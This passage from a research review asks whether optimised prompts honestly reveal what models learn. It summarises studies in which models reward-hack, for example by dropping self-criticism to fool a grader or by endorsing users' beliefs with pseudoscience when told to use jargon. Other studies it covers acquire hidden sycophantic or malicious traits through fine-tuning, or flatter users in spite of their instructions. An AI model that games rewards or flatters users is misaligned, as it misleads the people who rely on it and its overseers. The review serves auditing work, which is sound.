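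- In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience.

None of these leftovers is a pseudoprompt. The jargon rule is an ordinary instruction about vocabulary that anyone can understand. It doesn't mention agreeing with the user, but it still makes the model agree, perhaps because the jargon mostly appears in training texts that take such ideas seriously. Biddulph and Carroll suspect this may not be a big problem, because a careful person could notice the odd phrases and ask whether each might be a hack. A more dependable check is to measure the hacking again after the deletion, which is how they discovered that the leftovers mattered.

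### Habits the model already had

The text can also omit a behaviour because the model did not need to learn it. Biddulph and Carroll found this in an early version of Word Chain. They told the model to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism of itself even before optimisation. The reward favoured this behaviour, but the optimised prompt would not necessarily mention it because the model was already doing it. They then changed the request to make the model list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. After that, the model needed an instruction to avoid self-criticism, and an inspector could look for that instruction.

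Suppose, for example, that the model leaves out self-criticism in 90% of its answers under the seed prompt and in 93% under the optimised one. The optimised text only has to account for the three-point increase. The other 90 points come from the model's weights together with the seed prompt. A reader who finds nothing about self-criticism in the optimised text might wrongly conclude that the system criticises itself honestly, when it leaves out self-criticism in 93% of its answers.

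An optimised text therefore records, at best, how the system's behaviour has changed from what the model did before. To check the earlier behaviour for unwanted habits, an inspector has to run the model on the same tasks with the seed prompt. Reading the text cannot replace this step, because writing down a habit that already earned full marks would not have raised the score. Sanitisation doesn't help with such habits either, since there is nothing to delete. Somebody would have to add an instruction against them and test whether it works.

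The same point limits another use that Biddulph and Carroll propose, checking a reward for flaws before training a model on it. A developer could run GEPA on the reward, read the prompt and fix any exploit it describes. In Hinted MMLU that would mean removing accidental hints from the data, and in Word Chain, hiding the model's commentary from the grader. If the prompt describes an exploit and the score falls without that passage, the developer has good evidence that the reward can be exploited that way. If the prompt describes no exploit, the reward may be sound, or the model may have been exploiting it from the start. Biddulph and Carroll advise starting with a model that does not already hack the reward.

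### Strategies that did not make it into words

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. This shows that the trained models had learned something that GEPA could not put into a prompt, not that the prompts were incomplete descriptions of what the prompted model did. There are two possible reasons why GEPA could not put it into a prompt.

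The strategy may be hard to express in language, as Barnes feared for vision and protein folding. Or a suitable text may exist that the search failed to find. GEPA makes a few large changes to the text, while reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments to the weights. Biddulph and Carroll accept that some strategies may be inherently difficult to state, but they expect that better methods could recover much of the difference. They suggest, among other things, training the optimiser model by reinforcement learning, which could also make it less likely to write readable English.

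As a different remedy, they trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning on the same task and showed GEPA examples of its work. This improved GEPA's results and closed part of the gap, even when they withheld the teacher's chain of thought. The method could therefore work with a teacher that writes no reasoning, or writes reasoning that nobody can follow.

The improvement suggests that at least part of the original gap came from the search, since prompts could hold more than GEPA had found unaided. Developers can also use the method to study a model they have already trained, by having GEPA imitate it and then reading the resulting prompt as an account of what the model learned.

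Such an account is a hypothesis about the teacher. GEPA works from examples of what the teacher did and writes a rule that reproduces some of it. Suppose the teacher flatters users with a short stored history, and in the training data these are mostly the trusting ones. GEPA might write a rule about trust that fits every example, but the teacher and the prompted model would then behave differently towards a trusting user with a long history. The prompt is a reliable guide to the teacher only on inputs where somebody has compared the two models.

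### Describing fine-tuning with a prompt

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) study fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model's weights on a set of examples. They look for a system prompt that would account for those examples without changing the weights. They already know the lesson they are trying to recover, so it is possible to count how often a prompt captures it.

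The examples come from subliminal learning. A teacher model receives a system prompt that gives it a preference for cats, and then it continues sequences of numbers. The numbers have no visible connection with cats, so somebody who inspected them would see nothing wrong. Yet a second model, the student, may acquire the same preference after fine-tuning on them.

In theory the data still identify the teacher's prompt. Write s* for that prompt and s for any candidate. The loss for a candidate is

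L(s) = E[ −log p(y | x, s) ]

where the average runs over requests x and the answers y that the teacher gave under s*. The loss splits into two parts:

L(s) = H + KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

H is the randomness in the teacher's answers that remains even when s* is known, and it does not depend on the candidate. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the answers under s differ from those under s*. Both parts are averages over the requests. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt has a lower loss than the teacher's own. Hu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the weights, no other prompt has an equally low loss.

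This is the best case for completeness, because a short English text produced the entire effect. But the proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and rules out only exact ties, so a very different text may still come close to tying.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches in three steps:

1. It tunes a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data, in the place of the system prompt.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, so that the model has to put the vectors into words.
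3. It builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, measures the loss of all 64 on a batch of 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds it returns the draft with the lowest loss, whether or not that draft is the longest.

They tested it on data for four animals, with 10,000 examples each and five runs per animal, and compared it with nine other ways of searching for a prompt. The table gives a selection. The last column shows how often the model named the target animal as its favourite when given the prompt.

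| Prompt | Loss (lower is better) | Prompts containing the animal's name | Model names the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | | 4% |
| OPRO (a language model proposes prompts) | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GBDA (gradient search) | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO (the method SALVE builds on) | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

OPRO is the closest of these to GEPA and SkillOpt. One of its prompts for the cat data described the model as a strict numeric puzzle solver, which is a fair description of the visible pattern in the data but misses the cats. OPRO's prompts fitted the data worse than no prompt at all, so the score was not misleading. But an optimiser model can only write down a pattern it detects, and language models can't detect the animal by inspecting the numbers. When Hu and colleagues used data in which the instruction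 was visible in the answers, several of the other methods recovered related prompts.

GBDA and LARGO had almost the same loss, each closing a little under two thirds of the gap between no prompt and the teacher's prompt. GBDA's prompts were gibberish and never contained the animal's name, while LARGO's did in 7 runs out of 20. A good fit to the data is therefore poor evidence that the text states what can be learned from the data.

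A recovered prompt may also describe a lesson that the data could teach but the student never learned. SALVE often found the animal in data that had almost no effect on the student. Two Llama models barely changed their preferences after standard fine-tuning, although the prompts that SALVE recovered from their data named the animal. Both picked up the preference when Hu and colleagues trained them differently, by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into vectors. How much the student learned from the data therefore depended on the training method.

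In one experiment, the researchers biased the teacher by adding a vector to its internal activations instead of using a prompt, and SALVE recovered the animal much less reliably. In roughly a third of all runs, it found a draft that named the animal but chose another. A more generic text sometimes fitted the data better. Hu and colleagues suspect that, in general, a prompt can express less than a change to the weights, so the search compresses the effect of fine-tuning and loses part of it.

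Their last experiment used real preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. From 740,000 pairs they selected 25,000 that subtly favoured either sycophancy or malice. Fine-tuning on these pairs increased the trait in all five models they tried. To test the recovered prompts, they used a language model as an auditor, which read a prompt and made five predictions about how the fine-tuned model's behaviour might have changed. A second language model judged whether any of the five matched the hidden trait. A prompt's score is the share of ten attempts that succeeded.

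For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt with a high score, and prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost always scored near zero. The scores of single prompts varied much more. Hu and colleagues print one prompt drawn at random from each quarter of the scores. The four sycophancy prompts scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0, and the four malice prompts scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. The sycophancy prompt that scored 0.1 was a greeting from a friend and a film recommendation. An auditor with only that prompt would have had little chance of guessing that the data taught sycophancy, even with five predictions.

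The recovered prompts also contained things that were not in the data. One of the sycophantic prompts with a perfect score included a warning that the speaker was very judgmental about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues think the model that put the vectors into words invented this. They could recognise the invention because they knew which trait they had planted. An inspector who did not know the trait would have to test the fine-tuned model on questions about food to check the warning.

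## Whether the model does what the text says

Readable and complete instructions can still mislead an inspector, because the model may not act on them. The third premise is that the instructions are faithful, meaning that the model behaves as a competent reader of them would expect.

A prompt's instructions can fail to describe what the model does in two ways. The model may ignore an instruction, for example by writing five sentences when the prompt allows two. Or an instruction may raise the score for a reason unrelated to its meaning. Suppose a prompt tells a model to check every unit of measurement twice, and its physics answers improve, but the transcripts show that it never checks a unit and just writes longer solutions. An inspector who compares outputs with the prompt will soon notice the extra sentences in the first case. But the instruction about units seems to work, so she may rely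 on it until the model is given a problem with mixed units.

### Prompts that name the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, varied the meaning of prompts to see what effect it had. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task known as natural language inference. The researchers wrote more than 30 templates to join the two sentences. Some described the task, for example by asking whether the first sentence justifies the second. Others named a different task, such as deciding whether the first sentence is sports news, or contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

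Models learned the task just as fast with templates that made irrelevant remarks as with templates that described the task. Almost all of them also did about as well with some misleading templates as with correct ones. Results were generally much worse when no text joined the input sentences, so even an irrelevant template helped.

Most of these results are weak evidence about today's optimisers, because Webson and Pavlick usually trained the model's weights on a few examples that included the template. A model can learn the task from the examples without using the template's meaning. They did not train the weights when they tested GPT-3, which had 16 examples in its prompt and showed the same pattern, or when they tested models with no examples. In the tests with no examples, only the T0 models, which their developers had trained on hundreds of written prompts, did much better than chance.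 T0++, which had the most such training, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the types of template.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) then gave the templates to people. For the misleading templates, they chose sentence pairs for which the task named in the template and the inference task have opposite answers, so each answer shows which task the person or model performed. In one pair, the first sentence states that male rabbits are bucks and females are does, and the second states that a female rabbit is a buck. The sentences share many words, so the right answer to a question about similar words is "yes", but the second sentence does not follow from the first, so the right answer to the inference question is "no".

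People did the task that the template named. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep doing inference instead. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its behaviour varied a lot between templates. When one template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but GPT-4 judged inference every time.

When the template was an irrelevant remark, people fell back on inference about as often as the models did. A model that ignores the remark about bonito flakes therefore does what a competent reader would do, and the 2021 result for irrelevant templates is weaker evidence against the models than it first seemed. The comparison also shows that researchers can be wrong about how competent readers treat a text if they don't check with actual readers.

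### The Star Trek prompt

Battle and Gollapudi (2024) give a well-known example of an instruction that seems to work for the wrong reason. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, they used a DSPy optimiser to have Llama2-70B write its own prompts for school mathematics. In the best-scoring prompt for one set of 50 questions, a starship crew asks its commander to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. The model's answer then begins as a captain's log. Battle and Gollapudi conclude that expressing an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

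Their tables don't support that conclusion. With this prompt, the model solved 66% of the questions used in the search but only 52% of the 50 evaluation questions. Without a system message, it solved 60% of the evaluation questions. The difference of four questions could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement to explain.

Battle and Gollapudi also tried 60 combinations of hand-written phrases, including "This will be fun!" and "You are highly intelligent." When Mistral-7B wrote out its reasoning, it solved 35% of 100 questions with no system message and between 35% and 44% with the combinations. The phrases contain no advice about mathematics, so any benefit must come from something other than their instructions. But all 60 results share one baseline, and if that baseline was low by chance, every phrase would look helpful. When Llama2-70B answered without writing out its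 reasoning, it never did better with a phrase than without one.

### Three optimisers and a rule about JSON

Current optimisers write prompts with many separate rules, so a model can perform the right task and still break one of them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested whether this happens to rules that don't count towards the score. They preregistered their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, but in their own code repository rather than an outside registry.

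They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimiser model. The largest effects appeared on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several paragraphs. The initial prompt contained four requirements:

- Respond with a single JSON object (a standard format that other programs can read) and nothing else.
- Cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer.
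- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs don't contain enough information.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimisers could rewrite all of this, but the score they received was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. A program then checked the four requirements on 450 test questions. For each requirement, Han and Kim counted the questions on which the initial prompt met it and the optimised prompt did not, known as negative flips in the literature on model updates. They subtracted the questions on which the reverse happened and divided by the total to get what they call net regression.

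Exact match rose from 0.193 to between 0.406 and 0.536, while citations showed a net regression of 10.7 to 41.6 percentage points. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimisers damaged requirements they were not scored on.

Across HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, a second set of questions about short texts, the optimised prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases. In 27 of those 61 cases, the model nevertheless broke the requirement more often than before optimisation. Someone checking the optimised prompt for the four requirements would not have noticed this.

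Han and Kim then noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. They traced it in analyses that they had not preregistered:

1. The optimised prompts often led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object.
2. Responses had a limit of 200 tokens, and many reached it before the object appeared.
3. The checking program found no object in these responses, so it counted every applicable rule about the object's contents as broken.

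Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from responses without a readable object. When both prompts produced a readable object, invalid citations were slightly less common under the optimised prompts. Han and Kim also reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
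| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| No readable object, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable object, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression for citations, 200 tokens | | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Net regression for citations, 1,024 tokens | | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Reasoning before the object, 1,024 tokens | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

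With the higher limit, the apparent loss of citations disappeared, but the model still wrote reasoning before the JSON object. It did this in more than three out of five responses to MIPROv2's prompts, although the prompt required a JSON object and nothing else. The score did not penalise this because it was calculated from the first JSON object anywhere in the response. Writing out the reasoning may have helped the model combine facts from several paragraphs, though Han and Kim did not test that separately.

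Haiku had not followed the initial prompt's format rule either. It broke the rule on 90.4% of the questions, mostly by putting code-block markers around the object, which a program can easily strip out. Optimised prompts produced strictly valid JSON more often. The optimisers therefore replaced a harmless violation with one that can be serious, depending on what receives the output. A strict program would reject every response with reasoning in front, while a more tolerant one could still use it unless the token limit was tight.

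It is less clear how badly the optimised prompts would have misled a careful reader. Han and Kim's search for a key phrase couldn't detect another instruction that weakened or contradicted it. If a prompt told the model to reason step by step and also to output only JSON, a reader could see the conflict and would at least know what to test, whereas a prompt with only the format rule would have given her no warning.

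The study used one task model and three runs per optimiser on each task, and each run tried at most ten prompts. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780 with no unreadable responses. The combination of long reasoning and a short limit may therefore be specific to questions like HotpotQA's.

### Two gates that did not work

Han and Kim also tried two simple ways of protecting the unscored requirements. Neither met the criterion for success, which was to prevent at least half of the new violations without lowering exact match by more than one point.

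After the search, the selection gate compared the three best candidates from each run with the initial prompt. It accepted a candidate only if it had no net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA, the gate rejected all 21 candidates and returned the initial prompt in all nine runs, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. The 200-token limit still applied, and the gate counted each truncated response as a failure on several requirements.

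The threshold was also too strict for the amount of data. With 150 to 200 examples, one changed answer could disqualify a prompt. In three runs, the initial prompt was among the candidates, and it failed the comparison with its own earlier results by one or two answers.

During the search, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and reported to the optimiser model which requirement was broken. This raised the share of responses that were strictly valid JSON from 19.2% to 73.7% for GEPA's prompts, but their exact match fell from 0.536 to 0.474. For TextGrad's prompts, the share of valid JSON rose from 63.6% to 78.4%, and exact match fell by 14 points.

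The extra accuracy and the broken format rule seem connected, since the gated prompts produced less reasoning before the JSON object and were less accurate even with 1,024 tokens. An instruction allowing reasoning, perhaps in a separate field of the object, might have removed the conflict, but neither gate could change the format rule.

MIPROv2 kept the initial prompt in all six of its gated runs on the two question sets. Answers to the initial prompt nearly always broke the format rule, so almost all of them scored zero. GEPA and TextGrad faced the same problem and found better prompts. MIPROv2 received the same feedback, and Han and Kim could not explain why it did not find one too.

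### A rule about gentle challenge

A program can check all of Han and Kim's requirements. Many system prompts also contain rules about manner, such as being warm without being too agreeable, which are harder to check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in September 2026, checked a chatbot's conversations against both kinds of rule. People wrote the chatbot's prompts, so the results are about how a model treats instructions in general, not how an optimiser writes them.

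The conversations came from a randomised trial in which young adults thought through their career plans over four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering similar questions in a form. The trial ran first with students and then with a national sample, and the team rewrote the agent's prompt in between. Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 turns by what the agent and the participant did in them. Language models did most of the classifying, after the researchers checked them against two human coders.

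| Rule | Version of the prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | National sample | 72% of replies complied |
| End with a fixed script | Both | 97% to 98% of sessions complied |
| Ask one question at a time | Students | 39% of turns contained several |
| Collect at least 15 responses per session | Students | 7% of sessions complied |
| Do not automatically validate what the user says | National sample | 52% of turns contained praise or approval |
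| Ask gently challenging questions | National sample | 1.2% of turns contained a challenge |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that every rule the agent followed was one that somebody could check from the output. But the agent did not follow every checkable rule, and it broke two of the countable ones most or much of the time. Compliance with the two-sentence limit also fell during a conversation, from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

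Only one version of the prompt asked the agent to challenge people, but the agent did so in 1.2% of turns with the instruction and 1.1% without it. More than half of the national sample finished all four activities without being challenged once. Someone who compared the two prompts would have wrongly predicted a clear difference in the agent's manner.

The two groups of participants were different and the prompts weren't assigned at random, so the comparison can't rule out that the instruction had some effect. The human coders counted a turn as a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt the participant had not mentioned, and they agreed less on challenges than on any other category. Nobody gave human facilitators the same prompt to see how often they would challenge people. Still, someone who read an instruction to ask challenging questions would hardly expect the agent to leave most people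 unchallenged over four days.

Praise is a less clear case. Under the students' prompt, which contained only a mild caution against excessive positive feedback, 84% of the agent's turns contained praise or approval. Under the firmer wording, 52% did, or roughly a third if brief openers such as "Great" don't count. The firmer instruction may have partly worked, but the agent praised people about equally often whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, which is close to what the prompt forbade.

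Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that someone can check in a transcript, such as a limit of one phrase of praise per reply. To provide challenge, they suggest a second model used only to produce one counterpoint per session. They claim only that someone will notice when a model breaks the new rules, not that it will follow them better.

An instruction can also cause trouble because the model follows it. The prompts directed the agent to get a decision from participants at each stage. Participants it asked more often for a decision reported more doubt about their careers afterwards, even after controlling for their initial doubt. This was the only one of 32 such associations to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The causation may run partly in the other direction, because the agent asked again when people hesitated.

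### The same words in another place

A rule's position, as well as its wording, can affect whether a model follows it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on an essay task, with the same 160 rules placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

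Gemini Flash's compliance began to drop at an estimated 82 rules in the system prompt, but at only 46 in the user's message. An inspector who reads the rules in a separate file can't predict this without knowing how many other rules accompany them, where the deployed system puts them and which model receives them.

### Saying the same thing in other words

An inspector can find instructions that the model ignores by counting violations. To test whether an instruction works through its meaning, she can paraphrase it, ask other people to confirm that the meaning is the same, and run both versions on the same fresh examples. If the meaning produces the effect, both versions should have about the same effect.

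Models are often more sensitive to wording than this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests many rewordings of prompts that make a language model grade other models' answers. The rewordings averaged 0.93 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 0.80 is a common threshold for high similarity, but the verdicts still often disagreed. None of the six wording features studied, such as whether the prompt gives the model a role, consistently improved agreement.

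Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning. Three people rated how far the two prompts in each pair required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. That is high, but some pairs may still differ in ways that could change a verdict. These prompts did not come from an optimiser either.

An optimised prompt might well be more sensitive to rewording, since the search kept its exact wording for its high score. Part of that score may be luck on the development set, which a paraphrase would not share. An inspector who compares a paraphrase's newly measured score with the original's development score could therefore see a drop even if the prompt's effect depends only on its meaning.

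An instruction can also pass the test and still mislead a reader. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the rule about words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" survived sanitisation. It would probably still make the model endorse users' delusions if someone rewrote it with similar jargon, even though it doesn't tell the model to do so.

Webson and Pavlick's method helps with such cases because it changes the meaning while keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. For the format rule in Han and Kim's study, an inspector could replace "and nothing else" with permission to write reasoning first. If the same share of responses contained reasoning, the original words would not be restraining the model.

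### Moving the prompt to another model

Another test is to give the same prompt to a different model. Models from different developers have all learned from human writing, so they should share the ordinary meanings of words, but they are less likely to share an accidental response to a particular phrase. If a prompt helps only the model that the optimiser used, an inspector might suspect that the prompt works because of such a response.

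In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) applied this test to prompts that a variant of GEPA had written for scientific reasoning. They optimised prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 for writing algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each proof, and for answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then tried the prompts on three other models and compared them with GEPA's first prompt and with a detailed prompt of their own.

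| Score (%) | Algebra, first prompt | Algebra, final prompt | Algebra, hand-written | GPQA, first prompt | GPQA, final prompt | GPQA, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| GLM 5 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |

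Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains often come from "local" logic, meaning heuristics that suit one model and do not generalise. They point out that the hand-written prompt beat the optimised one for GLM 5 on algebra and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tasks.

The differences are too small to support that conclusion. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions. If so, each of the three defeats was by one question. The optimised prompt did at least as well as GEPA's first prompt on every model, and its largest gain over that prompt was four questions, on GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in the search.

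Gains may also be uneven because models need different advice. The final algebra prompt is mostly technical advice about Lean, such as a warning that one automatic method for inequalities fails with complex numbers because they have no order. This doesn't help a model that already knows it or one that makes other mistakes. A prompt can therefore fail to help a second model even when both models fully understand it.

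Other studies of transfer have mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts for chess puzzles by moving them between models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which covers 11 models and a difficult inference task, a prompt optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by an average of 1.4%. The second model gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions, so most of these prompts had little effect that could transfer.

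*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too. The gains were generally smaller than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases the optimised prompt did worse than the initial one. One would expect smaller gains if a prompt combines generally useful advice with corrections for one model's particular mistakes.

*APO-DD* (2026) comes closer to separating instructions from presentation. Its task was to sort the messages in a busy chat into separate conversations. In some runs an optimiser rewrote the task instructions, and in others it rewrote the format in which the model received the chat. Both kinds of change improved results on Qwen3.5-9B, the model used in the search. On Gemma-4-12B, the rewritten instructions equalled the initial prompt in one case and beat it in the rest, but the new chat formats mostly did worse than the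 initial one. This fits the idea that meaning transfers between models better than form, although at least one of the new formats also contained a few instructions.

The pseudoprompts in Deng and colleagues' study often worked on other models too, which is a problem for the transfer test. If gibberish can pass the test, so can a readable sentence that works through associations that the models share and a human reader would not guess.

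A paraphrase test would catch gibberish, because nobody can restate a string that has no ordinary meaning. It helps less with a fluent sentence that has a hidden effect. For such a sentence, the inspector has to write down what she expects it to make the model do, then check the outputs for that behaviour with the sentence included, with it removed, and with its meaning reversed.

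## What a score change says about a single instruction

The fourth premise is that an inspector can trace the effect of each instruction, usually by ablation. She could then delete the lines that do nothing and concentrate on the ones that matter. This works well if each instruction has its own effect, but if the effect depends on other instructions in the prompt, she can easily misread a correct ablation measurement.

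### The score of a set of rules

Suppose a prompt consists of separate rules. Write S for any selection of them and v(S) for the task model's average score when its prompt contains only those rules. Adding rule i changes the score by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

which is the rule's marginal contribution to S. Three definitions follow from it:

- The score is monotone if no marginal contribution is ever negative, so that adding a rule never does harm.
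- The score is additive if each rule makes the same marginal contribution whatever else is in the prompt. That contribution may be negative, but it is fixed.
- Two rules interact if the marginal contribution of one depends on whether the other is present.

An ablation of a rule measures how much the score changes when that rule is removed from the finished prompt and the rest is kept. If the score is additive, each rule contributes the same amount whichever other rules are present, so one ablation per rule is enough.

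This example uses invented numbers and ignores measurement error. A program reads the model's answer from the last line of its output. Rule A tells the model to write out its working, and rule B tells it to put only the final answer on the last line. With rule A alone, the working sometimes pushes the answer off the last line, while with rule B alone, the model tends to rush its answer.

| Rules in the prompt | Score |
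|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A | 55 |
| B | 58 |
| A and B | 70 |

Adding only rule A to an empty prompt lowers the score from 60 to 55, and adding only rule B lowers it to 58. The finished prompt, which has both rules, scores 70. Removing A from it lowers the score by 12 points, and removing B lowers it by 15. All four measurements are correct, but an inspector who saw only the first two would think both rules harmful, and one who saw only the last two would think both valuable. The two losses from removal add up to 27 points, although the rules together gained only 10, because each removal also eliminates the benefit of having both. If the rules' effects were additive, the finished prompt would score 60 − 5 − 2 = 53. The interaction between the rules accounts for the other 17 points.

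The Shapley value, from game theory, can be used to divide the 10 points between the rules. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) explains that it averages each contributor's marginal contribution over all possible orders of adding them. If A is added first, A contributes −5 and B contributes 15. If B is added first, B contributes −2 and A contributes 12. So A's share is (−5 + 12) / 2 = 3.5 and B's is (15 − 2) / 2 = 6.5.

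Shapley shares add up to the total gain, and a rule that never changes the score gets a share of zero. Rule A's share is 3.5 points, but adding or removing the rule never changes the score by that amount. A positive share doesn't mean that adding the rule to a given prompt will help, or that the rule is safe to use alone.

In this example, an optimiser that tests one new rule at a time and keeps it only if the score rises would never reach 70, the score with both A and B. Starting from 60, it would reject A because the score falls to 55, and B because the score falls to 58. The same problem occurs in evolution. *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes* (2019) describes mutations that are harmful individually but beneficial together, which create several local optima (points from which every small change makes things worse).

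SkillOpt can find such a pair because it tests up to four edits together, and GEPA can because it may rewrite the whole prompt. The log then shows that the edits together raised the score, but not how much each contributed. A line-by-line search would produce a more informative log but miss the pair.

An inspector would have to test every combination of rules to find every interaction between them. Twenty rules have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and each additional rule doubles that number. With 100 test questions per subset, testing them all would take more than 100 million runs of the task model.

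### Testing every combination of a few components

When there are only a few components, it is possible to test every combination. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers commonly add to an agent: tools, memory, an instruction to plan, instructions for structured reasoning, and a request to reflect after each step. The first results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, scored from 0 to 1 by how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

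| Components | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

In the first run, adding either reasoning or reflection to tools lowered the score, but adding both brought it most of the way back. The interaction was 0.284 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.271 = 0.126 in that run but only 0.045 over ten runs, so the first estimate was too high. Using all five components lowered the score more reliably, and the difference from tools alone was statistically significant.

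The same components had different effects on other tasks and models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model got 24% right with all five components and 42% without the instruction to plan. Adding reflection to tools helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA but hurt the small one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of components made almost no difference. An ablation result is therefore specific to the model and task tested, and some interactions may disappear as models improve.

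Liu also concludes that developers can assess components independently, which favours simple ablation. On HotpotQA, a formula that gives each component a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and adding terms for pairs of components made its predictions worse. But in 18 of the 20 largest departures from diminishing returns, a component's effect changed sign when it was combined with others.

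These results are compatible because tools had such a large effect. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204, and those without averaged 0.043. A formula that captures this difference will fit well even if it is wrong about the smaller effects. An inspector usually wants to know about the smaller effects, because it is clear without an ablation that a research agent does better with a search tool.

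Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, put instructions and worked examples before a much simpler question, "3+2=", and tested all 8,192 combinations on two models. Fixed effects for individual components explained 72% of the variation for one model and 77% for the other. The score was calculated from the probability of the answer "5", which avoids sampling noise, so interactions between components probably account for much of the rest. Helpful and misleading instructions also had inconsistent effects, so even for this simple sum, an instruction's wording was a poor guide to its influence.

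### Wrong answers in the training data

An inspector might hope instead to trace an instruction back to the mistake on a training example that it corrects. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested a popular account of how optimisers learn from such mistakes. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Optimisers such as ProTeGi and TextGrad treat written criticism as a similar signal. The optimiser model describes how the answers should change, then how the prompt should change to produce them, and then rewrites the prompt. If criticism worked like a gradient, wrong reference answers should lead to worse prompts.

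The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role. The tasks were the science questions in GPQA, logic puzzles called Web of Lies and arithmetic with made-up operators. Each optimisation used 30 training questions in ten batches of three. In the simple version, each new prompt automatically replaced the old one, and the researchers ran the optimisation 30 times. In the validated version, the program drafted three prompts per batch and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 further questions. This version used many more tokens, so they ran it only five times.

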